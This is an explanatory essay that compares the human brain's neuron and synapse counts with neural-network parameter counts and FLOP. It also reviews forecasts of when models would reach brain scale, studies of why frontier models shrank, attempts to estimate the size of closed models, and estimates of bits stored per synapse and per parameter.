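# Comparing AI Systems with the Brain: Parameter Counts, FLOP and the Timelines Built on Them

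## What is counted in a brain and in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of a great many simple arithmetic units with adjustable connections between them. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are such networks. Because the design is loosely based on nerve cells, people often gauge the size of these networks by comparing them with the human brain. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay on the future of mathematics, gives the usual figures: the brain has about 8.6 × 10^10 neurons and between 10^14 (100 trillion) and 10^15 synapses, while the largest artificial networks have 10^11 to 10^12 parameters. Mordecki calls such comparisons crude. Some forecasters have relied on them more heavily, extrapolating parameter counts to predict when machines would match people.

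People use the brain as a yardstick because it is the only known system with human abilities, and no theory gives the amount of computation needed to hold a conversation or learn a trade. The brain proves that a finite quantity of tissue, running on roughly 20 watts, is enough. A machine with a better method could manage with less, while one with a worse method could be the same size and still lack those abilities. Estimates based on the brain therefore assume that the difference in efficiency is not too large.

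### Neurons

A neuron is a nerve cell that takes in signals from other cells and, if they add up to enough, sends out a pulse of its own. For half a century, the accepted number of neurons in a human brain was about 100 billion, according to *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016). The current figure, 86 billion, comes from a count that Herculano-Houzel's group published in 2009.

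The newer figure comes from a method called the isotropic fractionator, which *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes and applies to carnivores. Researchers dissolve the brain tissue in detergent to free the cell nuclei, shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. Then they work out what fraction of the nuclei carry NeuN, a protein that marks neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, but they are too rare to change the total much.

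The 2009 study covered four brains, all from men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reconstructed the four neuron counts (roughly 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion) and showed that, with so small a sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Lent's reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), defends the usual figure, even though the lower count came from Lent's own group. Goriely seems right that the data cannot support two digits of precision. This hardly matters for a comparison with machines, because all nine brains fall between 62 and 95 billion, within a factor of two.

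The number of neurons in a human brain is a poor guide to the number of connections, because some neurons have far more synapses than others. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that only about 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Most neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and have only a handful of synapses each, according to *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have 200,000 synapses.

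### Synapses

A synapse is a connection between two neurons whose strength can change with learning. People usually compare a network's parameters to synapses, but the number of synapses in a brain is much less certain than the number of neurons. The detergent method can't count synapses because it destroys them, and they are only a few hundred nanometres across, so they can be seen clearly only under an electron microscope.

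Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain. The totals people quote are estimates, made by multiplying the synapse density in a tiny sample by a volume. Researchers have mapped a fruit fly's whole brain, which has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Scientific American. But *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites an estimate that imaging a whole human brain with a protocol that worked for the fruit fly would take 17 million years.

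The most influential density comes from Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003), in *Stereology of Neuronal Connections*, who worked on the brains of five young men. They sliced one hemisphere of each brain, laid a grid of points over the slices, and counted the points that landed on neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in humans. That gave the volume. For the density they took eight small blocks per brain, cut them into sections less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, and photographed neighbouring sections. A synapse entered the count if it was visible in one section and absent from the next, a rule that gives large and small synapses the same chance of inclusion. After a correction for shrinkage, the multiplication was:

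0.28 synapses per cubic micrometre × 590 cubic centimetres ≈ 165 trillion synapses

That is about 7,000 synapses for each neuron in the neocortex. The team counted an average of 288 synapses per brain, so each one counted represents more than half a trillion. The estimated totals for the five brains ranged from 130 to 193 trillion.

Sources that agree on the number of synapses in the human neocortex may all rely on the sample behind this count. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) gives 164 trillion for what look like the same five brains. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives about 150 trillion and probably draws on the same work, as does the figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron found in encyclopaedias.

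Newer microscopy gives different densities, some lower and some higher. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a cubic millimetre of one person's temporal cortex and found 150 million synapses, or 0.15 per cubic micrometre (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*). The same piece contains about 16,000 neurons, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. This synapse density is about half what Tang and colleagues found, and would give the whole neocortex about 90 trillion synapses.

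By contrast, Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, found 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, and cite 0.44 to 0.76 for other cortical areas under the same method. These densities apply only to the tissue between cell bodies and blood vessels, roughly nine-tenths of the volume in the region they studied. Even so, the range for the other areas would imply roughly 230 to 400 trillion synapses in the neocortex. Neither team set out to sample the whole cortex, so these totals are only a rough check, but the choice of density alone can change the estimate by a factor of four.

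These figures cover only the cortex. AI Impacts knew of no convincing estimate of synapse density for the rest of the brain, so it scaled up from the neocortex in two ways. The neocortex takes up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume, so if the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex. The neocortex uses about 44 per cent of the brain's energy, so if the number is proportional to energy use, the factor is about 2.3. AI Impacts applied these factors to an estimate of 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex (20 billion neurons with 7,000 each) and got 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain.

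Higher figures, up to 10^15, are common, but some are poorly supported. AI Impacts found that a Wikipedia figure of 7 × 10^14 came from multiplying 7,000 synapses by all 100 billion neurons, though the 7,000 seems to be an average for the neocortex alone. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, lists 3.6 × 10^14 based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but notes that the cited source does not contain the 29,800. (Nowinski reports a nearly identical average, 29,642, from a count on tissue with just 158 neurons.) The calculation can also change the total by a factor of two. Nowinski halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron because every synapse belongs to two neurons. The 7,000 from Tang and colleagues is already the total number of synapses divided by the number of neurons, so it should not be halved.

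The usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 is a spread of published figures, not a margin of error. Most of the actual counts support the lower part of the range.

### Parameters and tokens

A parameter is a number in a neural network that training adjusts. Most parameters are weights on connections. A unit with inputs 2, 1 and 4 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25 multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. It has three parameters, or four if it also adds a trained constant, as many units do. A layer in which each of 1,000 inputs feeds each of 1,000 units has a million weights.

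In this analogy, a unit roughly corresponds to a neuron and a weight to a synapse. Popular comparisons sometimes match parameters with neurons instead, a mistake that greatly changes the result. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. That is about twice the brain's 86 billion neurons, but by AI Impacts' estimate the brain has 1,000 to 1,800 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters.

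Language models process text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A common word such as "brain" might be a single token, while "neurostereology" might take four or five.

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses nearly all of its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component, called the router, that selects a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has 10 million parameters that it uses for every token, plus eight experts of 10 million parameters each, and the router selects two experts at a time. The model has 90 million total parameters, but only 30 million are active for any one token.

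### Operations per token

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. In the unit with three inputs, each weight called for one multiplication (of the input by the weight) and one addition (of the result to a running sum). That makes 2 FLOP per weight, and the same holds however many weights there are. A model with N active parameters therefore needs about

2N FLOP per token

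to run. The rule leaves out arithmetic that involves no weights, mainly the step in which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. For GPT-3, which could handle about 2,000 tokens of text at once, the omission comes to a few per cent at most. It grows with the length of the text.

Training takes about three times as much per token. The network first runs forwards and predicts the next token of the training text, at the usual 2 FLOP per weight. The training program then compares the prediction with the token that really came next and works backwards through the layers to find out how each weight should change. This backward pass does two things at every weight:

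- It multiplies the error at the unit's output by the input that came in through the weight. The result shows how to change the weight.
- It multiplies the same error by the weight itself, so as to pass the error back to the previous layer.

Each product goes into a running sum, so each job again takes one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs 4 FLOP per weight, the forward pass 2, and the sum is 6. With D for the number of training tokens and C for training compute, the total FLOP spent on training, the rule is

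C = 6ND

The program must also update the weights, but only once per large batch of tokens, so the computation this adds per token is small enough to ignore.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Since the model is dense, N is simply its 175 billion parameters, and the two rules give:

- running: 2 × 175 billion = 350 billion FLOP per token
- training: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^23

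Training GPT-3 thus took as much arithmetic as running the finished model on 900 billion tokens.

### Stocks, rates and totals

A model's parameter count is the same whether or not the model is running. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a rate. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, which accumulates over weeks or months. People often confuse these quantities, partly because "FLOPS" can mean operations per second while "FLOPs" is the plural of FLOP.

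| | Human brain | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses (AI Impacts) | 1.75 × 10^11 parameters |
| Rate | FLOP/s, on which estimates differ widely | 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s at ten tokens per second |
| Total | the rate multiplied by the time spent learning | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training |

GPT-3's FLOP/s depends on how fast it runs. At ten tokens per second it performs 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and at a hundred tokens per second it performs ten times as many, with the same parameters. Its parameter count doesn't determine its total training compute either. If OpenAI had trained the model on twice as many tokens, the training compute would have doubled and the parameter count would have stayed at 175 billion. The same training compute can also be performed at different rates. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^17 FLOP/s would need about 36 days to perform the 3 × 10^23 FLOP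 used to train GPT-3, and one ten times as fast would need less than four.

For the brain, only the number of synapses comes from anything like counting. To convert that number into operations per second, researchers have to assume how often each synapse is active and how many operations each activation is equivalent to.

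## Making a timeline from parameter counts, and how past ones fared

To predict when a neural network will have as many parameters as the brain has synapses, a forecaster picks a synapse count and assumes, usually without argument, that one parameter is worth one synapse. The forecaster then works out how fast the largest models have been growing and extends that growth until it reaches the target. If the growth is exponential, each doubling takes the same time, and the calculation fits on one line:

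date = start + doubling time × log2(target / current size)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target parameter count to the largest model's. If the largest model has 25 trillion parameters and the target is 100 trillion, two doublings remain, which take two years at one doubling a year. The doubling time is the number of months between the releases of two past models divided by the number of doublings between their sizes.

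### Three fits to the GPT series

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives parameter counts for OpenAI's best-known models. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion. GPT-4, released two years and nine months after GPT-3, had a reported 1.8 trillion, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, the parameter count grew about 1,500-fold. That is 10.5 doublings in 24 months, or one every 2.3 months. Getting from 175 billion to 100 trillion takes another 9.2 doublings, so the wait from GPT-3's release in mid-2020 is

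2.3 months × 9.2 ≈ 21 months

which gives early 2022.

Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was much slower, at 3.4 doublings in 33 months, or one every 9.8 months. At that rate, starting from 1.8 trillion parameters at GPT-4's release in March 2023, the remaining 5.8 doublings would take 57 months, until December 2027.

Sizes fell after GPT-4. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, has about 200 billion parameters, a ninth of GPT-4's reported size. Fitting the formula to those two models gives a negative doubling time and puts the 100-trillion-parameter model in early 2021, before either of them existed. The fit gives no usable date because a shrinking series never reaches a larger target.

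| Models used for the fit | Doubling time | Date for 10^14 | Date for 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 2.3 months | early 2022 | autumn 2022 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9.8 months | late 2027 | late summer 2030 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | none, since sizes fell | none | none |

Raising the target from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses adds 3.3 doublings, which take less than eight months at the fast rate and almost three years at the slow rate. The tenfold uncertainty about the brain therefore matters less than the choice of models, which moves the date for 10^14 by nearly six years even if one ignores the period when parameter counts shrank. A line drawn from GPT-1 to GPT-4, ignoring GPT-3, reaches 10^14 in March 2025.

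The result also depends heavily on GPT-4's size, because the calculation uses it twice, as the starting point and in the growth rate. If GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters instead of 1.8 trillion, the doubling time would be 13 months and the date would move from December 2027 to June 2030.

### Forecasts on record

People were making such forecasts before GPT-1. In 2017 a forum commenter noted that Google's largest networks had gone from 1 billion parameters in 2012 to 130 billion in 2016, and called this a hundredfold increase in five years. The commenter expected a machine with 100 trillion parameters in about 2022, and expected it to do most of what people can do. The arithmetic was loose, since a hundredfold increase every five years gives about 2024.

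Early in 2021 a blogger applied the same method to a higher target, 700 trillion parameters. That figure comes from multiplying 7,000 synapses per neuron by 100 billion neurons, a calculation AI Impacts had criticised. The blogger started from Google's Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. Model sizes would pass 700 trillion by 2030 if they doubled every year, which looked modest beside recent growth, or by 2026 if they quadrupled every year. Both forecasts used a mixture-of-experts model as their latest data point, so they counted total rather than active parameters.

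In August 2021, the chip company Cerebras announced what it called the first "brain-scale" AI system. The company said that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and that its new hardware could support models of up to 120 trillion parameters, which it described as "synapse equivalents" (Cerebras, 2021).

That claim was about storage, since Cerebras had paired its processor with up to 2.4 petabytes of external memory, or 20 bytes for each of the 120 trillion parameters. It had not trained a model of that size. Training a dense model that large on the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3 would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by the 6ND rule, nearly 700 times GPT-3's training compute.

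Barnett's *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (2020) is a question about this milestone on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. It opened in February 2020, when the largest published language model had 17 billion parameters, so a Yes required models to grow nearly 6,000-fold in less than six years. The 203 people who answered put the chance of a Yes at 90 per cent. Metaculus resolved the question as Yes on 28 March 2022, almost four years before the deadline.

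The system that led to that Yes was most probably BaGuaLu, judging by its size and date. Researchers in China presented it that spring and reported that it could train a mixture-of-experts model with 174 trillion parameters, of which about two billion were used for each token.

The trend from GPT-1 to GPT-3 predicted the date the question resolved to within about a month, but those two models were dense and the model that resolved it was not. GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year later, was reportedly still 55 times too small to meet the forecast. The 2017 commenter also had the right year for the parameter count, but nobody has claimed that BaGuaLu could do most of what people can do.

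In January 2023 Metaculus opened a stricter question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), which keeps the deadline but rules out mixtures of experts such as BaGuaLu. Without that restriction, people reached the milestone four years early. The forecast for the stricter question stood at 28 per cent when 35 people had answered, and the list of related questions beside Barnett's later showed 15 per cent. No developer had announced such a model when the question closed on 1 January 2026, so the answer is almost certainly No. The largest dense model that Erdil mentions, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, has 405 billion parameters and would have to be about 250 times larger to qualify.

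Forecasters still expect very large parameter counts. Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained before 2030 have?* once had a median answer of about 2,080 trillion, which has since dropped to 1,440 trillion and then to 1,010 trillion. That is still about 10^15, the top of the usual range for the brain's synapses. The most recent of these forecasts gives a 25% chance of a total below 190 trillion, close to BaGuaLu's 174 trillion. That would make sense if most forecasters treat BaGuaLu's 2022 result as a record that somebody will beat. The median is not a forecast for commercial chatbots.

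Traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, ran into the same problem of definition. One market, *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists by the end of 2025?*, lists a 10-trillion-parameter model called M6-10T as the public record, so whoever wrote that entry either did not know of BaGuaLu or did not count it. A trader asked whether it would be enough to merge 1,400 copies of Llama 2, add a router that picks two of them for each token, and train the result a little further. The answer was yes, if the total reached 100 trillion. (The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, so 1,400 copies come to 98 trillion.)

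A later market, *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025), closes this loophole by accepting only models that are "pretty good". Its text gives the example of someone uploading 100 trillion random parameters, which would not count. The rule improves the question, but it is needed because the parameter count alone doesn't show whether a model is any good.

### Why the leading models shrank

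In December 2024, Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, argued that frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, had become roughly ten times smaller than GPT-4. A forecaster in 2023 would have expected the next models to be several times larger than GPT-4. If parameter counts had kept growing at the rate seen from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the largest models would have had about 8 trillion parameters by the time Erdil published his analysis (he rounds this to nearly 10 trillion).

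Some of Erdil's evidence came from models that anyone could download and check for size. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, did better overall on standard tests than the original GPT-4. For models whose developers keep the size secret, he estimated it from speed and price, because a larger model needs more arithmetic and memory traffic per token, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

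| | Output speed, tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil then modeled the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. He estimated that GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters, to comfortably deliver more than 100 tokens per second. He thought this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. He guessed 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates are least certain where they rely on prices, because a company can lower its prices by cutting its profit margin instead of shrinking its model. GPT-4o's speed, roughly two to three times that of GPT-4 Turbo, is harder to explain without a smaller model.

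Erdil's main explanation is demand. A company trains a model once but pays to run it on every token, and running costs rise with the number of parameters. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, usage grew so fast that running costs came to dominate. It then made sense to train a smaller model on more text than the compute-optimal design calls for, which is the split between model size and training data that gives the lowest prediction error for a given amount of training compute. Meta moved in this direction between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Both have a 70-billion-parameter version, but Llama 3's took far more compute to train. Companies also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Erdil thinks both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were made this way.

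Researchers had also changed their minds about how to divide compute between model size and training data. OpenAI's research in 2020 had favoured very large models trained on comparatively little data. In 2022 DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that, for the same compute, a smaller model trained on more data performs better. GPT-3 dates from the earlier period, so part of the rapid growth in parameter counts up to 2020 followed advice that researchers later abandoned.

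The other two causes Erdil gives are new uses for compute. Models had begun to write long chains of reasoning before answering, perhaps ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, which made cheap, fast tokens more valuable. Developers were also using models to generate training text, which let them put more compute into training without making the new model larger.

Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last. The correction from Chinchilla could happen only once, and he doubted that demand would jump so suddenly again. Better chips would also make larger models affordable. He gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a chance of about 60 per cent that frontier models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

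He estimated that existing hardware could run a 100-trillion-parameter model at 10 to 20 tokens per second for $3,000 per million output tokens, 300 times the price of GPT-4o. An hour of output at that speed would cost between $108 and $216, which is why he compared using the model with hiring a person. He speculated that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that spends longer reasoning, which would leave companies little reason to build a brain-sized one.

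### Model sizes in 2026

The most reliable evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. In November 2025 the largest was Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 1 trillion parameters, according to *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?*. By the following spring DeepSeek V4 Pro had reached 1.6 trillion. That is less than the reported size of GPT-4, which came out three years earlier.

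Only estimates exist for the parameter counts of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk discloses more about models from his company xAI, but outsiders cannot check his figures. In late 2025 he told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. In April 2026 he posted a list of models in training, which Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026) reproduces. The list includes four language models of 1 to 1.5 trillion parameters, one of 6 trillion and one of 10 trillion.

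However, Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026) reports that by July the current model was Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion parameters, and that Musk was announcing a successor with 2 trillion. If all these statements are right, xAI was selling a model half the size of the one it had sold a year earlier. A forecaster who plotted the announcements would then see rapid growth even though the released models had become smaller.

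In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate the size of closed models by testing how many obscure facts they know. A model cannot work out by reasoning the year in which a particular bridge opened, so it has to store that fact in its parameters. Earlier research suggests that each parameter can hold about two to four bits of factual knowledge. Li put 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to 93 open models of known size and found that each tenfold increase in total parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. This relationship can be used to convert a closed model's score into an estimate of its size.

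The revised version of the paper estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Its range for Grok 4 is 0.6 to 6.3 trillion, which includes Musk's figure of 3 trillion.

Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. Most predictions were within a factor of two, but Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, was estimated at 18 billion, and a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia at 490 billion. Only two of the models used for calibration have more than 1 trillion parameters. Refusing to answer questions also lowers a model's score, and therefore its estimated size. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version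 4.8, and he attributes the drop to more frequent refusals.

The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran Li's code and found two serious problems. Li deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models, which guess wrongly more often, so the line relating score to size was too shallow and high scores translated into too many parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including one about the location of Cape Simpson, a name shared by capes in Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica.

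Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence regard the gap between the original and corrected estimates as a sign that the method is unreliable, and do not present 1.5 trillion as the true size. Li largely agreed. He replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days, that defensible scoring choices gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revision drops the deduction for wrong answers, removes 89 questions, and gives a wide interval that seems to reflect fairly how precisely the test can estimate model size.

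Li's revised scores allow a rough check on the shrinking that Erdil described. GPT-4 got 68.6 per cent and GPT-4o got 65.4 per cent, which on Li's line correspond to about 625 billion and 390 billion parameters. Both the reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 and Erdil's 200 billion for GPT-4o fall within the margins of error. But the scores suggest a much smaller drop than the ninefold one between those two figures, unless training on more text let GPT-4o store more facts per parameter. Erdil also forecast that the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, but Li's interval for GPT-5, 0.6 to 6.3 trillion parameters, is too wide to test this.

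Growth in parameter counts does not appear to be returning to its 2018 to 2020 pace. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies dividing scarce computing power between the initial training on text, further training and running the finished model, which leaves less for the initial training. The research firm Omdia reports in *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown by only about 5 per cent a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold in the previous two years. Omdia's analyst attributes the slowdown to AI agents, which get some of their performance from using software tools.

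Starting in 2021 makes growth look slow, because the largest models by then already included mixtures of experts such as the Switch Transformer. If parameter counts did grow at 5 per cent a year, they would double every 14 years and rise from 2 trillion in 2026 to 100 trillion in about 2106.

A forecaster who prefers to extrapolate from the GPT series has to assume a size for GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026. If it has 4.7 trillion parameters, Li's central estimate, then growth at the rate since GPT-4 would reach 100 trillion in early 2036. If it has 15.1 trillion, the date is early 2029. If it has 1.5 trillion, it is smaller than GPT-4, and the formula again gives no date.

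## How many parameters a synapse is worth

Forecasters who extrapolate parameter counts to the number of synapses assume that one parameter is worth one synapse. They might mean that the two store about the same amount of information, or that a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be about as capable as the brain. Measurements give the storage claim some support. Capability is harder to compare because it also depends on which synapses one counts and how much data the network or person has learned from.

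### Bits per synapse

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Something that can be in any of eight equally likely states stores log2(8) = 3 bits. The number of bits a synapse can store depends on how many different strengths it can reliably hold.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated this number from the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. Most synapses there sit on spines, tiny bulbs on the branches of the receiving neuron. Stronger synapses have larger spine heads, so size can stand in for strength. The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, which contained 449 synapses. The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest.

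To work out how many strengths fit in that range, the researchers also needed to know how precisely the brain sets each one. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, had made on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair had the same history of signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecise the process is. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the two head volumes were nearly identical, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3 per cent of the mean. When one axon contacted two different branches, the figure was 39 per cent.

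The last step was to work out how many sizes fit into a 60-fold range if an ideal observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time:

number of sizes = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The factor of 1.015 converts the 69 per cent threshold into standard deviations. Each size is about 17 per cent larger than the one below it, and 26 such steps cover a 60-fold range. Since log2(26) is about 4.7, Bartol and colleagues concluded that a synapse can store 4.7 bits.

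Later estimates are mostly lower. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) found only 6.5 distinct synapse sizes, or 2.7 bits, in another part of the rat hippocampus. The number rose to 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits, half an hour after the researchers induced long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that neuroscientists associate with learning. So the capacity of a synapse isn't fixed, even within one small region.

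Taking log2 of the number of sizes also assumes that all sizes are equally common, whereas small spines far outnumber large ones. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* uses information theory instead. For the region that Bartol and colleagues studied, it gives 24 sizes but only 4.1 bits, compared with 4.6 bits if all 24 were equally common. For the region in the 2018 study, it gives 5 sizes and 2 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* covers several mammals and gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine.

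These estimates leave out the wiring. An axon passes many neurons that it could connect to, so the choice of partner also holds information. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* cites estimates of 5 to 10 bits per synapse for strength and wiring together, then divides by ten because the brain probably stores things redundantly, which leaves about one bit. The factor of ten is a guess, but some reduction is reasonable because raw capacity overstates how much a system usefully stores.

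Reading a synapse's strength is also slow, because most synapses often fail to respond to a signal, whereas a computer reads a parameter exactly every time. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse with a 10 per cent chance of responding would have to receive about 1,300 signals before its average response reflected its strength to within 8.3 per cent, which would take 22 minutes at one signal per second.

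### Bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of language models by training them on random sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried log2(2048) = 11 bits and a sequence 704 bits. Random sequences contain no grammar or facts that would help a model guess the next token, so the model can only do better than chance by memorising them.

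The researchers measured memorisation as compression. Before training, a model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,048, so encoding that token takes 11 bits. If training raises the probability to one half, encoding it takes 1 bit, so the model has memorised the other 10.

Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on more and more sequences. Each model memorised more at first, then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is as much information as 36,000 sequences contain. The average over all the models was about 3.5 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

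The team first stored each parameter as a 16-bit number. When they repeated the experiment with 32-bit numbers, capacity rose only to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits held no retrievable data.

As with synapses, the estimate of bits per parameter depends on the method. Li cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows Morris and colleagues' method but has the models memorise random labels, and gets about 0.8 bits. Morris and colleagues also tested capacity only in tiny models, so applying their figure to a model with a trillion parameters means assuming that it holds at 50,000 times the size of the largest one they tested.

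Dividing bits per synapse by bits per parameter gives an exchange rate:

| Bits per synapse | Bits per parameter | Parameters per synapse | Parameters equal to 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 (Bartol and colleagues) | 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 1.3 | 130 trillion |
| 2.7 (Bromer and colleagues) | 3.6 | 0.75 | 75 trillion |
| 1 (*Grandmother cells*, after redundancy) | 3.6 | 0.28 | 28 trillion |
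| 4.7 | 0.8 (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 5.9 | 590 trillion |

The best-known figures, 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter, happen to fit the one-to-one assumption closely. Other defensible choices change the target parameter count by a factor of about 20.

### Why equal storage does not mean equal usefulness

What a network can do depends on both the information it stores and how it uses that information. A memory card can't converse, even though each cell in a common type of flash memory stores three or four bits, about as much as a synapse or a parameter.

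An artificial neural network can use one parameter in many places. An image-recognition network typically learns one small set of weights for detecting edges and applies it at every position in the picture. As far as anyone knows, the visual cortex can't share synapses in this way, so each patch of it has to learn edge detection separately. If an edge detector takes 100 weights and there are 10,000 positions, the artificial network needs 100 parameters and the brain needs a million synapses. Language models also apply the same parameters to every token in a text.

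Other differences raise the number of parameters a synapse might be worth. A synapse's strength can change within seconds and over days, while a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. A neuron's branches may also do something more complicated with their inputs than add them up. Nobody knows how many extra parameters it would take to imitate these features.

A system's capacity is also different from what it has learned. When Morris and colleagues trained their models on real text, memorisation rose until the models were full. After that it fell, and the models began to learn patterns that also helped with new text. Today's language models are far past that point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained it on about 7,000 gigabytes of text, so it could have stored at most a small fraction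 of that text word for word.

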